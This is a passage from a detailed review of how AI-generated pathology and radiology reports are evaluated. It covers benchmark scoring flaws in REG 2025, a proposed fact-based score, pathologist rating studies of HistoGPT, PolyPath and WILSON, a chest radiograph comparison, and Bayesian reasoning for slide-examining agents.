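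That advantage partly reflects the template, because the organisers wrote every reference report to a fixed structure and a model that reproduces it gains points. Lee and colleagues accept that the format may suit such methods. ICGI's restriction also works like a fixed list of phrases, which prevents some nonsense but stops the model from describing an unfamiliar finding in a new combination of words. The winning method's results are therefore a poor guide to how a system without a fixed vocabulary would perform.

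The tree has a different weakness, which is that an early mistake limits every later choice. For a breast lymphoma, ICL_PathReport's system wrote "prostate lymphoma". It identified the disease correctly but had started with the wrong organ. A laboratory could easily prevent this particular error, since the request form already names the organ.

### Unstable numbers and overconfident diagnoses

One prostate biopsy in the test set had cancer in 5% of the tissue. Three teams correctly reported the type of cancer, its Gleason score (based on the patterns the cancer forms) and its grade group, but gave the tumour volume as 15%, 50% and 90%. Lee and colleagues call such errors numeric hallucination. All three reports scored between 0.9749 and 0.9751, even though the volumes they gave describe very different patients. Urologists consider how much of a biopsy contains cancer when they choose between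 monitoring and treatment.

Reports with the wrong Gleason score received about 0.73, and four teams that wrote "No tumor present" received 0.39 to 0.41. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score follows the severity of the error. It ranks these groups correctly, but it barely separates 15% from 90% and gives about two fifths of the available points to a report that misses a cancer completely.

The way language models learn helps to explain the unstable numbers. The training penalty depends on the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the correct figure is 5, the penalty is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on 15 or on 90, so training does not directly favour near misses over wild guesses. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the images may lack the necessary resolution and that the training data do not show which region a number refers to. It would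 be more direct to have software outline the tumour, measure it and insert the result in the report.

Small errors of judgement can also change a grade. Pathologists grade breast cancers by adding three scores from 1 to 3, for gland formation, the appearance of the nuclei and cell division. A total of 6 or 7 is grade II, and 8 or 9 is grade III. Glands in less than 10% of the tumour score 3 points, and glands in 10 to 75% score 2. One tumour in the test set scored 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. If a model had judged the glands to cover 12% of that tumour, the total would have been 7, which is grade II. The models' breast grading errors mostly concerned gland formation and cell division, which both depend on estimating or counting.

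Other reports were more specific than the slide supported. Models labelled fibroepithelial lesions, a broad group of breast growths, as fibroadenoma (benign) or phyllodes tumour (which can be malignant). They also replaced a lung diagnosis of "non-small cell carcinoma, favor adenosquamous carcinoma" with a definite subtype. A clinician who reads a definite diagnosis has no reason to order the test that would settle the question.

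Models often labelled atypical ductal hyperplasia as ductal carcinoma in situ. Some of these answers may be defensible, because pathologists often disagree about the boundary between the two. But random disagreement would produce errors in both directions, and Lee and colleagues describe the models as erring towards cancer. That error could lead to unnecessary surgery.

Lee and colleagues describe the models as notably robust on diseases with fewer than 10 cases in the dataset, and some results support this. One team correctly identified a fundic gland polyp, a benign stomach growth with only three training examples, but most teams called it chronic gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Most also diagnosed chronic gastritis in a case of melanoma in the stomach, which only one team recognised. The comparison included 11 rare-disease cases, so a team's result on them could depend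 on one or two slides.

### The cases that the organisers removed

The organisers removed about 1,900 cases (15.4%) from an initial collection of roughly 12,400. Some slides had too little tissue, poor staining or blurred scans. Others were good slides whose diagnosis remained equivocal after expert review, such as stomach biopsies that lay between high-grade dysplasia and well-differentiated cancer. Lee and colleagues report only the combined total, so the number of equivocal cases is unknown.

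Removing doubtful cases made the reference reports more reliable, which is a sensible aim given how noisy the labels are for such cases. But a laboratory has to report those cases too. If a model were right on 85% of the clear cases and 50% of the removed ones, its accuracy across the original collection would be about 80%, and the removed cases would account for 38% of its errors. None of those errors would appear in REG 2025's scores, and they would probably affect many of the hardest treatment decisions.

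The organisers applied the exclusions before dividing the data, so the training data also contained few examples in which the right answer was to leave the question open. This may have contributed to the models' overconfident diagnoses.

The organisers also simplified the cases by cropping slides that held several specimens into separate images, so that each image had its own diagnosis. In the data that Yang and colleagues used for their case-level model, a case had 2.4 slides on average, so a model must decide which slide matters and combine findings that may differ. REG 2025 did not test this, and it gave the models no patient history or additional stains.

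REG² Challenge's *Pathologist REasoning-Guided REport Generation Challenge* (2026), from the organisers of the follow-up competition, states that the 2025 measures did not capture clinical correctness, negation or the omission of safety-critical findings. The new competition scores the reasoning that leads to a report and the model's answers about particular regions of a slide. According to REG² Challenge's *Data description*, about 12,000 training cases come with a chain of questions and answers that ends in the report. The second test set has only 70 cases but counts for 70% of the final score. If each case were scored as right or wrong, a model with 80% accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

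### Scoring facts instead of words

In *PathReportEval*, Singh, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that compares facts. They trained four existing report-writing methods (WSI-Caption, HistGen, BiGen and SCOUT), which some of the team had developed, on three datasets. They paired each method with three image encoders (CONCHv1.5, UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1), which gave 36 combinations. All 36 used the same software for preparing slides, training models and generating text.

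The Clinical Report Quality Score (CRQS) first converts the generated and human reports into fields, such as diagnosis, grade and tumour volume. For the REG 2025 data it uses 18 fields, five of which are key: diagnosis, histologic type, tumour grade, Gleason score and depth of invasion. The score then combines four fractions.

In an invented example, a reference report on a prostate biopsy has seven fields: organ, specimen type, diagnosis (adenocarcinoma), histologic type (acinar), Gleason score (7), grade group (2) and tumour volume (5%). Three of these are key fields. The generated report gets six fields right, but it gives the volume as 90% and adds calcification, which the reference does not mention.

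| Component | Formula | Invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical fact coverage (CFC) | Reference fields that the generated report gets right ÷ all fields in the reference | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Key information recall (KIR) | Key fields that the generated report gets right ÷ key fields in the reference | 3/3 = 1 |
| Hallucination rate (HR) | Generated fields that the reference lacks or contradicts ÷ all fields in the generated report | 2/8 = 0.25 |
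| Clinical discordance score (CDS) | Fields on which the reports disagree ÷ fields present in both | 1/7 = 0.14 |

The main text of the paper combines them as follows:

CRQS = [0.3 × CFC + 0.4 × KIR + 0.2 × (1 − HR) + 0.4 × (1 − CDS)] / 0.7

There is a mistake here. The weights add up to 1.3, so a perfect report would score 1.3/0.7, or 1.86, although Singh and colleagues give 0.7 as the maximum before division and 1 as the maximum after it. An appendix has a different version, which subtracts the two error rates:

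CRQS = [0.3 × CFC + 0.4 × KIR − 0.2 × HR − 0.4 × CDS] / 0.7

The second formula gives a perfect report a score of exactly 1. The results almost certainly come from this formula, because one of the paper's examples scores −0.0714 and the first formula cannot produce a negative number. If so, the scale runs from about −0.86 to 1, not from 0 to 1 as the paper states. The invented report scores 0.55/0.7 = 0.79 with the second formula and 1.64 with the first, which is above the stated maximum of 1.

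With the corrected formula, a report on the same biopsy that named the organ and specimen correctly but stated that there was no tumour would score −0.16, a much clearer warning than the 0.4 a similar mistake received in REG 2025. CRQS would also catch the missing "no" about the dermis if the software read the sentence correctly, because invasion is a key field in the lists for the other two datasets.

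It handles numbers less well. Tumour volume is not a key field, so the invented report keeps a fairly high score despite a figure 18 times too large. If the software requires an exact match, an answer of 15% would lose as many points as 90%. A report that omitted the volume and the calcification would score 0.94. Preferring an omission to a false number makes sense only if the pathologist notices that the number is missing.

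| Dataset | Range of BLEU-4 across the four methods | Range of CRQS across the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA, long and varied reports | 0.10–0.12 | 0.18–0.19 |
| HistAI, many tissue types | 0.11–0.13 | 0.27–0.29 |
| REG 2025, short template reports | 0.75–0.77 | 0.69–0.70 |

The dataset affected scores far more than the method did. Models scored well on short reports written to a template and badly on reports that look more like ordinary hospital text. In the TCGA data, from a US cancer research archive, about half of the facts in the generated reports lacked support in the reference reports. That result is more relevant to free-text reporting than the high scores on REG 2025. The image encoder could also matter more than the method. SCOUT's CRQS on REG 2025 ranged from 0.68 with one encoder to 0.74 with another, while the averages for the four methods differed by less than 0.02.

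Implementation may matter as much. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, HistGen scored 0.55 on ROUGE on the Phase 2 slides, well below the winner's 0.86. When Singh and colleagues retrained HistGen, it scored 0.86 on their REG 2025 test slides. The test slides differed, so HistGen's two scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on claims that a new model beats an older one that someone else built and tuned.

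Singh and colleagues conclude that word-overlap scores are poor substitutes for clinical correctness, and their two examples illustrate this well. In one, the model reported a low-grade precancerous change of the cervix where the reference had a high-grade one, and it scored 0.43 on METEOR and −0.07 on CRQS. In the other, the model described a reactive lymph node correctly but in different words from the reference, and it scored 0.01 on METEOR and 0.91 on CRQS. However, the cervix example lies on a grading boundary, and CRQS treats the reference as the truth, so it penalises defensible answers and real findings that the pathologist left out.

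Singh and colleagues give only two examples and do not compare CRQS with pathologists' ratings, so they do not show whether it generally agrees with pathologists. The accuracy of CRQS also depends on the software that extracts the fields, which can make errors on complex or ambiguous reports. *HARE* (2025) describes a similar measure that extracts medical terms and the relations between them, and argues that measures designed for radiology reports do not suit the wider vocabulary of pathology. Its developers tested it against expert evaluations. Its correlation with them was 0.168 higher than that of the next best measure, a radiology tool called GREEN, and it also outperformed ROUGE and METEOR. This is better support for scoring facts than Singh and colleagues' two examples.

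### Replacing a generated report with a stored one

Halici and colleagues entered REG 2025 as the team MedInsight-ViseurAI and came eighth, with a score of 0.81 in Phase 2. Their model writes a report from up to 2,500 patches taken at several magnifications. A second model converts the report into a list of 384 numbers and compares it with the training reports. If the similarity to the closest one exceeds 0.85, the system uses that training report instead of the generated text.

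Replacing a generated report with a stored one can raise benchmark scores for reasons that have little to do with reading the slide. The stored reports follow the same template as the hidden reference reports, and common diagnoses recur in nearly identical words. If a model writes a slightly garbled version of a common report, the replacement restores the standard wording, which improves BLEU, ROUGE and perhaps KEY. Halici and colleagues do not give the score without the replacement step, so its contribution is unknown.

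The step only checks whether two texts are similar, without re-examining the slide, and a threshold of 0.85 may not be strict. In Phase 2 of REG 2025, 17 of 22 teams had an average EMB score above 0.85, including one whose KEY score was only 0.40. EMB uses a different language model, so the thresholds are not equivalent, but these scores show that texts with quite different medical content can count as similar.

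Suppose the model correctly writes that a prostate biopsy has a Gleason score of 7 and a tumour volume of 5%. The closest stored report might have the same diagnosis and Gleason score but a volume of 90%. If that report replaced the model's text, the patient's report would contain another patient's tumour volume. Across a large test set, better wording in many common cases could outweigh a few errors like this and raise the average score, but the patient with the wrong figure would not benefit.

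Replacing generated text with a stored report also removes a useful warning. Halici and colleagues show one output that reads "Fibrocystic tumor favor change", where the reference has "Fibrocystic change". A pathologist would see at once that something had gone wrong. If a stored report is wrong, it contains no such clue, so the pathologist would have to examine the slide to find the error.

Halici and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement step may suppress valid rare diagnoses. If the training set has no report for a rare disease, the closest match may be a report on a common disease with similar wording. The step also cannot be relied on to correct serious errors. In one of their examples, the report still describes invasive breast cancer after replacement, while the reference has only carcinoma in situ.

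MTS_REG_2025, another team in the competition, retrieved several similar stored reports and gave them to a language model to use in writing a new one. Lee and colleagues found that this approach did better on rare cases but was less reliable on common ones. A system could also show the pathologist the retrieved case and its slide next to the draft, so that they can see any difference in grade or tumour volume before signing the report.

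## What pathologists say when they rate generated reports

A pathologist can look at the slide when judging a generated report, which a scoring formula cannot do. Researchers have asked pathologists either to choose between a generated and a human report or to score each one. HistoGPT, the skin model, is the most useful case because Tran and colleagues tested it with and without the correct diagnosis and had pathologists at three hospitals score the same reports.

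### HistoGPT with the diagnosis supplied

The Munich collection behind HistoGPT covers 167 skin diseases. It has 870 cases of basal cell carcinoma and 770 of ordinary moles, but only a handful of cases of some other diseases.

A Munich report gives the final diagnosis first, then the microscopic findings, then a short conclusion headed "critical findings". HistoGPT follows the same order. For a guided report, the researchers type "Final diagnosis:" and the correct answer, and the model continues. For an unguided report, they type only "Final diagnosis:" and the model supplies the diagnosis. Even in an unguided report, the model writes the description after the diagnosis, so the description is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

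For the guided test, Tran and colleagues drew 100 random cases from the Munich test set. Two dermatopathologists who had not helped build the collection saw the slides with the generated report and the original human report, unlabeled and in random order. They chose the report that described the case better or answered that there was no difference. They found no difference in about 45% of pairs, preferred the generated report in about 15%, and preferred the human report in the remaining 40% or so. When they had a preference, they chose the human report nearly three-quarters of the time.

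The generated reports did better on common, uniform diseases. In about 90% of cases of seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, neither rater preferred the human report. But on the five most common diseases, the two raters agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.09). If both had used the three answers in the overall proportions of 45%, 15% and 40%, they would have agreed on 39% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.09 would mean they agreed on about 44%. Their combined verdict is therefore a weak guide to what a third dermatopathologist would prefer.

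The guided test also removed the hardest part of the task by giving the model the diagnosis. Without guidance, the best version of HistoGPT named the correct diagnosis in 49% of the Munich test cases. If the 100 rated cases were typical, the prompt replaced a wrong diagnosis in about half of them. Supplying the diagnosis did not fully correct the rest of the report, since Tran and colleagues found that guided reports tended to be better when the model would have reached the right diagnosis on its own.

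Much of a skin report also follows from the diagnosis alone. The researchers measured the share of dermatological terms in the original report that reappeared in the generated one, and the supplement to the paper gives the results for several comparisons:

| Text compared with the original report | Share of terms matched |
|---|---|
| Another patient's report with a different diagnosis | 44% |
| Text-only model given the correct diagnosis but no slide | 61% |
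| HistoGPT (medium version), unguided | 64% |
| Another patient's report with the same diagnosis | 66% |
| HistoGPT (medium version), given the correct diagnosis | 67% |

HistoGPT clearly gets information from the slide, because its unguided reports match far more terms than an unrelated report does. But once the diagnosis is known, the slide adds only about six percentage points over a model that doesn't use it, and the guided report matches the original about as well as another patient's report would. A rater who finds no difference between two reports may therefore be comparing two standard descriptions of the same disease. Details that distinguish one patient's lesion from another's, such as whether it reaches the specimen's edge, need separate checks.

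### HistoGPT without the diagnosis

Pathologists at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, University Hospital Münster in Germany and Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands rated unguided reports on routine cases from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (beyond expectation). A score of 3 meant a generally accurate report with variations that would not affect care, and a score of 2 meant a partially accurate report with variations that could.

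The Mayo Clinic sample came from one week of work and contained 84 specimens from 52 cases:

| Mayo Clinic specimens | Scores |
|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 24 of 25 scored 5 |
| Ordinary moles | 4 of 4 scored 4 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis | 15 of 21 scored 3 or 4 |
| Inflammatory and other non-tumour conditions, and repeat excisions with no tumour left | 15 of 25 scored 0 or 1 |
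| Melanoma | 2 of 2 scored 0 |

This pattern matches the training data. HistoGPT was trained on hundreds of basal cell carcinomas but only 167 melanomas, and most of the rarest categories in its training data are inflammatory diseases. At Münster, 20 of the 31 reports on the five most common kinds of growth scored 3 or higher, but the sample also included nine rarer growths that lowered the average.

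Tran and colleagues call the reports accurate for the most common growths because each of those diseases averaged a score of 2 or higher, but by their definitions a report that scores 2 could affect care. On 50 Dutch cases, the Radboud pathologists gave 32 reports a score of at least 2 and only 13 a score of at least 3, so the share of successful reports is 64% or 26%, depending on the threshold.

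The study also did not score the original human-written reports. One pathologist at each hospital scored the generated reports, and a second checked the scores. Without scores for the human reports, it is hard to tell how many of the low scores are due to the model and how many are due to cases where any report would score poorly.

### Three hospitals, one set of reports

Pathologists from the Mayo Clinic and Münster also scored the generated reports on the 50 Dutch cases:

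| Raters | Reports scored 3 or higher |
|---|---|
| Radboud | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Münster | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Mayo Clinic | 33 of 50 (66%) |

All three groups rated the same text for the same slides. The Mayo Clinic raters must have found at least 20 reports acceptable that the Radboud raters found unacceptable, so the two groups can have agreed on the acceptability of at most 60% of the reports. Their kappa was 0.055, close to chance. Münster agreed somewhat more with the other two groups (kappa 0.295 with Radboud and 0.254 with the Mayo Clinic).

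Some of the disagreement was justified. The Radboud raters lowered scores when HistoGPT named the wrong subtype of basal cell carcinoma, because the subtype affects treatment under Dutch guidelines. The scoring rules told raters to ignore subtypes unless they affected patient safety, so a mistake that mattered in the Netherlands could be harmless elsewhere. Other differences had less to do with the patient. The Radboud raters also lowered scores for awkward translations from German, such as "nevus cell nevus" for a common mole, although the rules told them to ignore wording.

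A result such as "66% of the reports are acceptable" therefore depends on the raters and the treatment rules they work under, as well as on the model. Averaging the three groups gives 49%, which none of the hospitals found. A hospital that wants to know whether the reports suit its patients needs ratings from its own pathologists, and even those depend on what the raters count as acceptable.

Under the scoring rules, the suggested score is 3 when one diagnosis is squamous cell carcinoma in situ and the other is bowenoid actinic keratosis, a form of actinic keratosis that closely resembles it. This is fair to the model because pathologists often disagree about that boundary. But a report on the forearm lesion could label a cancer as a precancerous change and still receive an acceptable score.

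### The errors behind the scores

HistoGPT often missed melanoma, which the two Mayo cases were too few to show. On two public collections that contain only melanomas, the largest version of the model named melanoma in 45% and 32% of cases without guidance. Accuracy rose to 66% and 72% when the researchers added a small, separate classifier that only distinguished melanoma from everything else. That helps when someone already suspects melanoma, but it still missed more than a quarter of the tumours in each collection. The model also diagnosed an early invasive melanoma as squamous cell carcinoma; the tumour's growth pattern resembled that of squamous cell carcinoma in situ.

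HistoGPT also tended to diagnose non-existent tumours in repeat excisions, where a surgeon removes more tissue around the site of an earlier cancer. These specimens often contain only scar. Tran and colleagues think more context would reduce the problem, which is plausible because a request form would usually mention the earlier operation. A false report of remaining cancer could lead to another operation.

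Some reports contradicted themselves. For a squamous cell carcinoma with bowenoid features, the generated description mentioned bowenoid cells and sun-damaged connective tissue, which both fit the correct diagnosis, but the conclusion was basal cell carcinoma. Another report correctly gave seborrheic keratosis as the final diagnosis but listed a viral wart in the critical findings. A pathologist could notice such contradictions by reading the whole report, but a clinician who reads only the conclusion would miss them.

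The reports also contained smaller errors. The model mistook red blood cells for eosinophils, white blood cells that can point to an allergic reaction, and it missed a scabies mite. In one basal cell carcinoma, it correctly described a nearby cyst that had no bearing on the diagnosis. A rater has to decide whether such a detail makes a report better or worse.

Ratings are also limited because raters who score one report per case are scoring one random sample, and another might get a different score. HistoGPT, for example, mentioned the mole in only 1 of 10 resampled reports. If each new report has a 10% chance of mentioning it, ten reports will all miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and it takes 22 reports to bring that below 10%. Even then, only a small minority of the reports contain the correct diagnosis. GPT-4 merged the reports without seeing the slide, so it could not check which one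 was right. In their supplement, Tran and colleagues propose generating thousands of reports and having specialised classifiers check each medical term against the slide.

For surgical margins, the researchers could compare the model's answers with the original reports instead of asking for an overall impression. The largest version of HistoGPT recognised 76% of the margins that contained tumour but only 39% of those that were clear, for an overall accuracy of 64%. These figures imply that about two thirds of the margins contained tumour, so always answering "positive" would have been slightly more accurate. This weakness could easily go unnoticed in a general rating of report quality, because "margins clear" is one short phrase in a long description.

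HistoGPT's estimates of tumour thickness were also unreliable. On 94 Munich cases whose original reports gave a thickness, the medium version's typical error (the root mean square error) was 1.8 mm. Tran and colleagues state that HistoGPT is for research only and may not be used in patient care.

### Rating the human report as well

In Google's study of its multi-slide model, *PolyPath*, pathologists rated human and generated reports on the same scale. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that can take very long inputs, on about 350,000 slides from a US teaching hospital. PolyPath reads the slides from one specimen in a case and a label giving the tissue and procedure, then writes the diagnosis without a full microscopic description.

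Two pathologists reviewed 105 specimens with two to five slides each. Half of the specimens came from common sites (large bowel, skin and cervix) and half from less common ones. For each specimen, the pathologists scored four texts in random order without knowing the sources: the original diagnosis, the multi-slide model's text, and texts from two simpler systems built on a model that reads one slide at a time. A score of 5 meant the text was highly accurate, 4 meant it had an error or omission without clinical significance, and 3 meant it had a clinically significant error or omission. The researchers dropped one specimen because a rater needed more context to judge any of the texts.

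| Source of the text | Average score out of 5 | At least as good as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 4.58 | |
| Multi-slide model | 4.11 | 68% |
| Single-slide model, one slide chosen at random | 3.80 | 60% |
| Single-slide model, with a language model choosing among its texts | 3.77 | 61% |

The 68% has a confidence interval of 60 to 76%. This is a good result for a model that covers many organs, but easy specimens may account for part of it. Two texts that both score 5 count as equally good, so even a weak system can tie with the original report on an easy specimen. A much weaker system that looked at only one random slide from each specimen reached 60%, which suggests that many specimens were easy. The average scores show a clearer difference, with the original reports scoring significantly higher than the multi-slide model's texts.

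In the remaining 32% of specimens, the original was better. A case often includes several specimens, and the patient needs correct text for each. If each generated text independently had a 68% chance of being at least as good as the original, there would be about a 31% chance that all three texts in a three-specimen case were at least as good.

The model did best on specimens with normal findings, matching or beating the original in 80% of them. It did so in 57% of specimens with mild abnormalities, such as inflammation and benign growths, and in 75% of those with serious ones, such as cancer. Serious findings can be easier to describe than subtle ones, but errors on serious findings do more harm, so the higher rate does not mean the model is safer for cancer than for inflammation.

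Performance fell on specimens with six or more slides, and the measures of shared wording dropped steadily as the number of slides rose. Pathologists rated only 16 specimens with six to nine slides, but they also found the quality lower. Specimens this large made up about 8% of the test set, but they often come from cancer operations, where the report has to combine tumour size, depth and margins from many slides. The model was also trained on far fewer of them, about 7,200 compared with 49,000 specimens with two to five slides.

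Raters found errors in the original reports too. In 17 of 208 readings (8%), a rater scored the original below 4, meaning a clinically significant error or worse. In one breast biopsy, the original graded the cancer as grade 1, while both raters favoured grade 2. One rater gave the generated text a 5 and the original a 3. The other gave the generated text a 4 but doubted its statement that carcinoma in situ was present, and would have ordered further stains to check. A scoring formula that treated the original as the truth would have penalised the model for the wrong thing here.

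The original diagnosis for one oesophagus biopsy was acute inflammation, and a special stain had found no fungus. The generated text added herpesvirus and fungal infection, and one rater gave it a 3. If that text had gone straight into the patient's report, a doctor could have prescribed antiviral and antifungal drugs for infections that were not there.

### Ratings of models from 2026

Five pathologists who had not worked on the *WILSON* model scored captions from *WILSON* and two other models on a scale of 0 to 10, without knowing which model had written each one. They saw the slide beside a reference caption based on the original report, and were told to score how far each generated caption agreed with the reference. A rater who followed this instruction would mark down a true finding that the reference left out, so these scores have some of the same weakness as the formulas.

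The raters compared WILSON with PRISM and PRISM2, two earlier models. The table shows average scores, adjusted for differences between slides and between raters, and how often raters judged each model's caption the best of the three:

| Model | Mayo Clinic slides (50): average | Best caption | Outside slides (48): average | Best caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILSON | 5.76 | 42.0% | 4.58 | 54.2% |
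| PRISM2 | 5.41 | 24.8% | 0.64 | 2.8% |
| PRISM | 3.62 | 11.5% | 2.39 | 19.9% |

Raters chose WILSON's captions as the best of the three more often on the outside slides, even though the captions' average score was lower there. This happened because PRISM2's captions had become much worse. A reader who saw only how often raters preferred WILSON could have concluded that it improved on unfamiliar slides.

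Testing on Mayo data may also have favored WILSON more than it appears. The Mayo reference captions came from the same process that produced WILSON's training captions, so WILSON had learned to write in their style, while the other two models had not. *WILSON* says the comparison partly measures adaptation to local reports, and calls the model's output a draft that a pathologist has to review.

PRISM2's developers found a similar gap between answering questions and writing reports. Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*, trained the model on 2.3 million slides. Without further training, it matched commercial products on yes-or-no questions about invasive cancer in the prostate and breast, and outperformed one for the lymph nodes. A pathologist then reviewed its answers and written summaries for 50 specimens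 from 10 kinds of tissue. The error rate was 7 to 11% for answers but much higher for summaries. Most errors were invented findings or omissions, and in some summaries the model misstated a finding it had reported correctly when asked directly.

This contrast matters for direct entry because a summary has to include every important finding without a prompt for each one. Vorontsov and colleagues also had the model fill in fields of the College of American Pathologists' template for breast biopsies with invasive cancer. The model distinguished ductal from lobular carcinoma, the two most common types, very well. It did much worse when it chose among 20 possible types, and the researchers conclude that completing a full report remains challenging.

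A heart study suggests that omissions may be the larger problem outside pathology too. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, two readers rated reports on X-ray films of the heart's arteries without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written them. They judged 76% of the AI reports and 88% of the doctors' reports usable. They flagged invented findings at about the same rate in both, 17% and 14%. The unacceptable AI reports nearly always missed a serious narrowing near the start of a main artery. The readers rated each report on its own instead of choosing the better of two, so the study measured whether a report was good enough to use, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

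Raters disagree about text even when no image is involved. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), a Japanese study, five pathologists and three clinicians scored explanations written by language models. About a quarter to a third of the scores were 4 or 5, meaning useful with little or no revision. The highest intraclass correlation for a single pathologist was 0.138 for any model, where 1 is perfect agreement.

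Averaging over several raters makes scores more reliable. With a single-rater reliability of r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For five raters and r = 0.138, this gives 0.44, which matches the study's result. Reaching 0.8, a common target for good reliability, would take 25 pathologists. Most studies of generated pathology reports use one to six, so a small difference between two models' average scores could easily change with a different group of raters.

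### Chest radiographs, where a CT scan can check the rating

Pathologists' ratings are hard to check because the slide is usually the best evidence available. Ratings of chest radiograph reports can be checked against a CT scan taken on the same day, which shows many findings more reliably. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared reports from five models with radiologists' reports on 478 emergency patients in Seoul, all of whom had a same-day CT scan. Three chest radiologists rated all six reports on each radiograph without knowing who or what had written them.

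| Source of the report | Serious, unacceptable miss | Acceptable as is or after minor edits | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

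AIRead, a commercial model, did better than the radiologists on both misses and acceptability. This is strong evidence that generated reports can reach the standard of routine human reports on a narrow task, although one author works for AIRead's maker. Conditions also partly favoured the models, because residents wrote most of the radiologists' reports and a doctors' strike had increased the workload of the specialists who wrote the rest. However, some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before they finalised their reports, which would have helped them.

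Clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. Lingshu's reports were among the clearest, but they contained the most serious misses. The model missed all nine cases of pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung and can make it collapse. A clinician without time to check the image would have little reason to doubt such a clearly written report.

The CT scans also revealed errors that raters had treated leniently. AIRead found cloudy areas in the lung in 200 of the 257 patients who had them, compared with 156 for the radiologists. But it also reported them in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT scans showed none, while the radiologists did so in 33. MedGemma reported them in 116 of the 221, yet raters found its reports nearly as acceptable as the radiologists'. Lim and colleagues suggest this is because its reports, which had a median length of 275 words, listed many possibilities, and the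 scoring system mainly penalizes missed findings.

The AIRead study counted a statement as a hallucination only if nobody could derive it from a single front-view radiograph, such as a comparison with an earlier image or a remark about the patient's history. It counted a false report of a pneumothorax as an error of interpretation. AIRead's 0.3% hallucination rate therefore does not mean that it almost never reported something that was absent, and it is not comparable with rates in pathology studies that count every unsupported finding.

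### Rare errors and missing context

Before letting AI-written descriptions go directly into clinical reports, a hospital needs to know how often they contain an error that could harm a patient. An average score is a poor measure of this because many good reports can outweigh a few dangerous ones. In the Mayo sample, the reports on the 25 basal cell carcinomas and the two melanomas had a combined average of at least 4.4 out of 5, even though both melanoma reports scored 0.

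The small size of the studies makes rare errors hard to detect. If raters read n reports and find no severe error, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If raters find no severe errors in 50 reports, the upper 95% confidence limit on the severe error rate is still about 6%, or one patient in 17. To show that severe errors occur in fewer than one report in 1,000, they would need to read about 3,000 reports and find none. They would need a separate sample for each rare disease that matters, because 3,000 routine skin biopsies might contain few melanomas that look like something else.

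Raters can miss errors that the slides alone don't reveal, and a larger sample would not fix this. Most of the pathology raters judged the text against the routine slides, without the request form or the results of further tests. In one case, HistoGPT diagnosed actinic keratosis when the patient had acute graft-versus-host disease, in which donated immune cells attack a transplant patient's skin. The tissue resembled actinic keratosis. The original diagnosis exposed the mistake, but a rater who had only the slide would not have known about the transplant and might have accepted the generated report.

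## Tests of whether AI can find the evidence itself

HistoGPT wrote its report from a single summary of the slide, so it could not go back and look more closely at a doubtful area. A pathologist decides where to look next based on what she has already seen. Since 2025, several research groups have built AI agents that examine whole-slide images in a similar way. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, such as enlarging one region, and uses the result to choose the next one.

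### How one more look can change the diagnosis

A pathologist starts with several possible diagnoses, suggested by the request form and a first look at low magnification. She picks the region, magnification or ancillary test most likely to distinguish them, records what she finds and what is absent, and revises the probability of each diagnosis. She stops when more evidence is unlikely to change the report. Ledley and Lusted described medical diagnosis in terms of probability in *Science* in 1959. *BayesPath* (2026) applies Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, to AI agents that examine slides.

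The arithmetic is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A finding's likelihood ratio is how often it occurs in one disease divided by how often it occurs in another. Suppose a pathologist is deciding whether a biopsy like the one from the forearm shows melanoma in situ or squamous cell carcinoma in situ. The figures below are invented.

| Evidence | How often in melanoma in situ | How often in carcinoma in situ | Likelihood ratio | Odds of melanoma | Probability of melanoma |
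|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request form: scaly red patch | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| First region: single pale cells high in the epidermis | 60% | 10% | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Neighbouring region: disorderly keratinocytes through the full thickness | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 9% |
| SOX10 stain: negative | 2% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

A system that stopped after the first region would report melanoma in situ. Examining one more region makes carcinoma more likely, but the remaining 9% chance of melanoma is still too high to ignore. The stain is positive in 98% of melanomas and 5% of carcinomas. It is worth ordering because a positive result would raise the probability of melanoma to 65%, making it the more likely diagnosis again. The stain is negative, and a positive result from another stain of the same quality would raise the probability to only about 4%, so the pathologist can reasonably stop.

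This calculation can go wrong in two ways that matter for agents. First, multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that each finding is new evidence. If an agent enlarged the same pale cells twice and counted them twice, the probability of melanoma would rise from 60% to 90% without any new information. Second, the absence of a finding is evidence only if someone looked where it would appear. If nobody examined the hair follicles, "no follicle involvement" has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

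### Supplied evidence and searching alone

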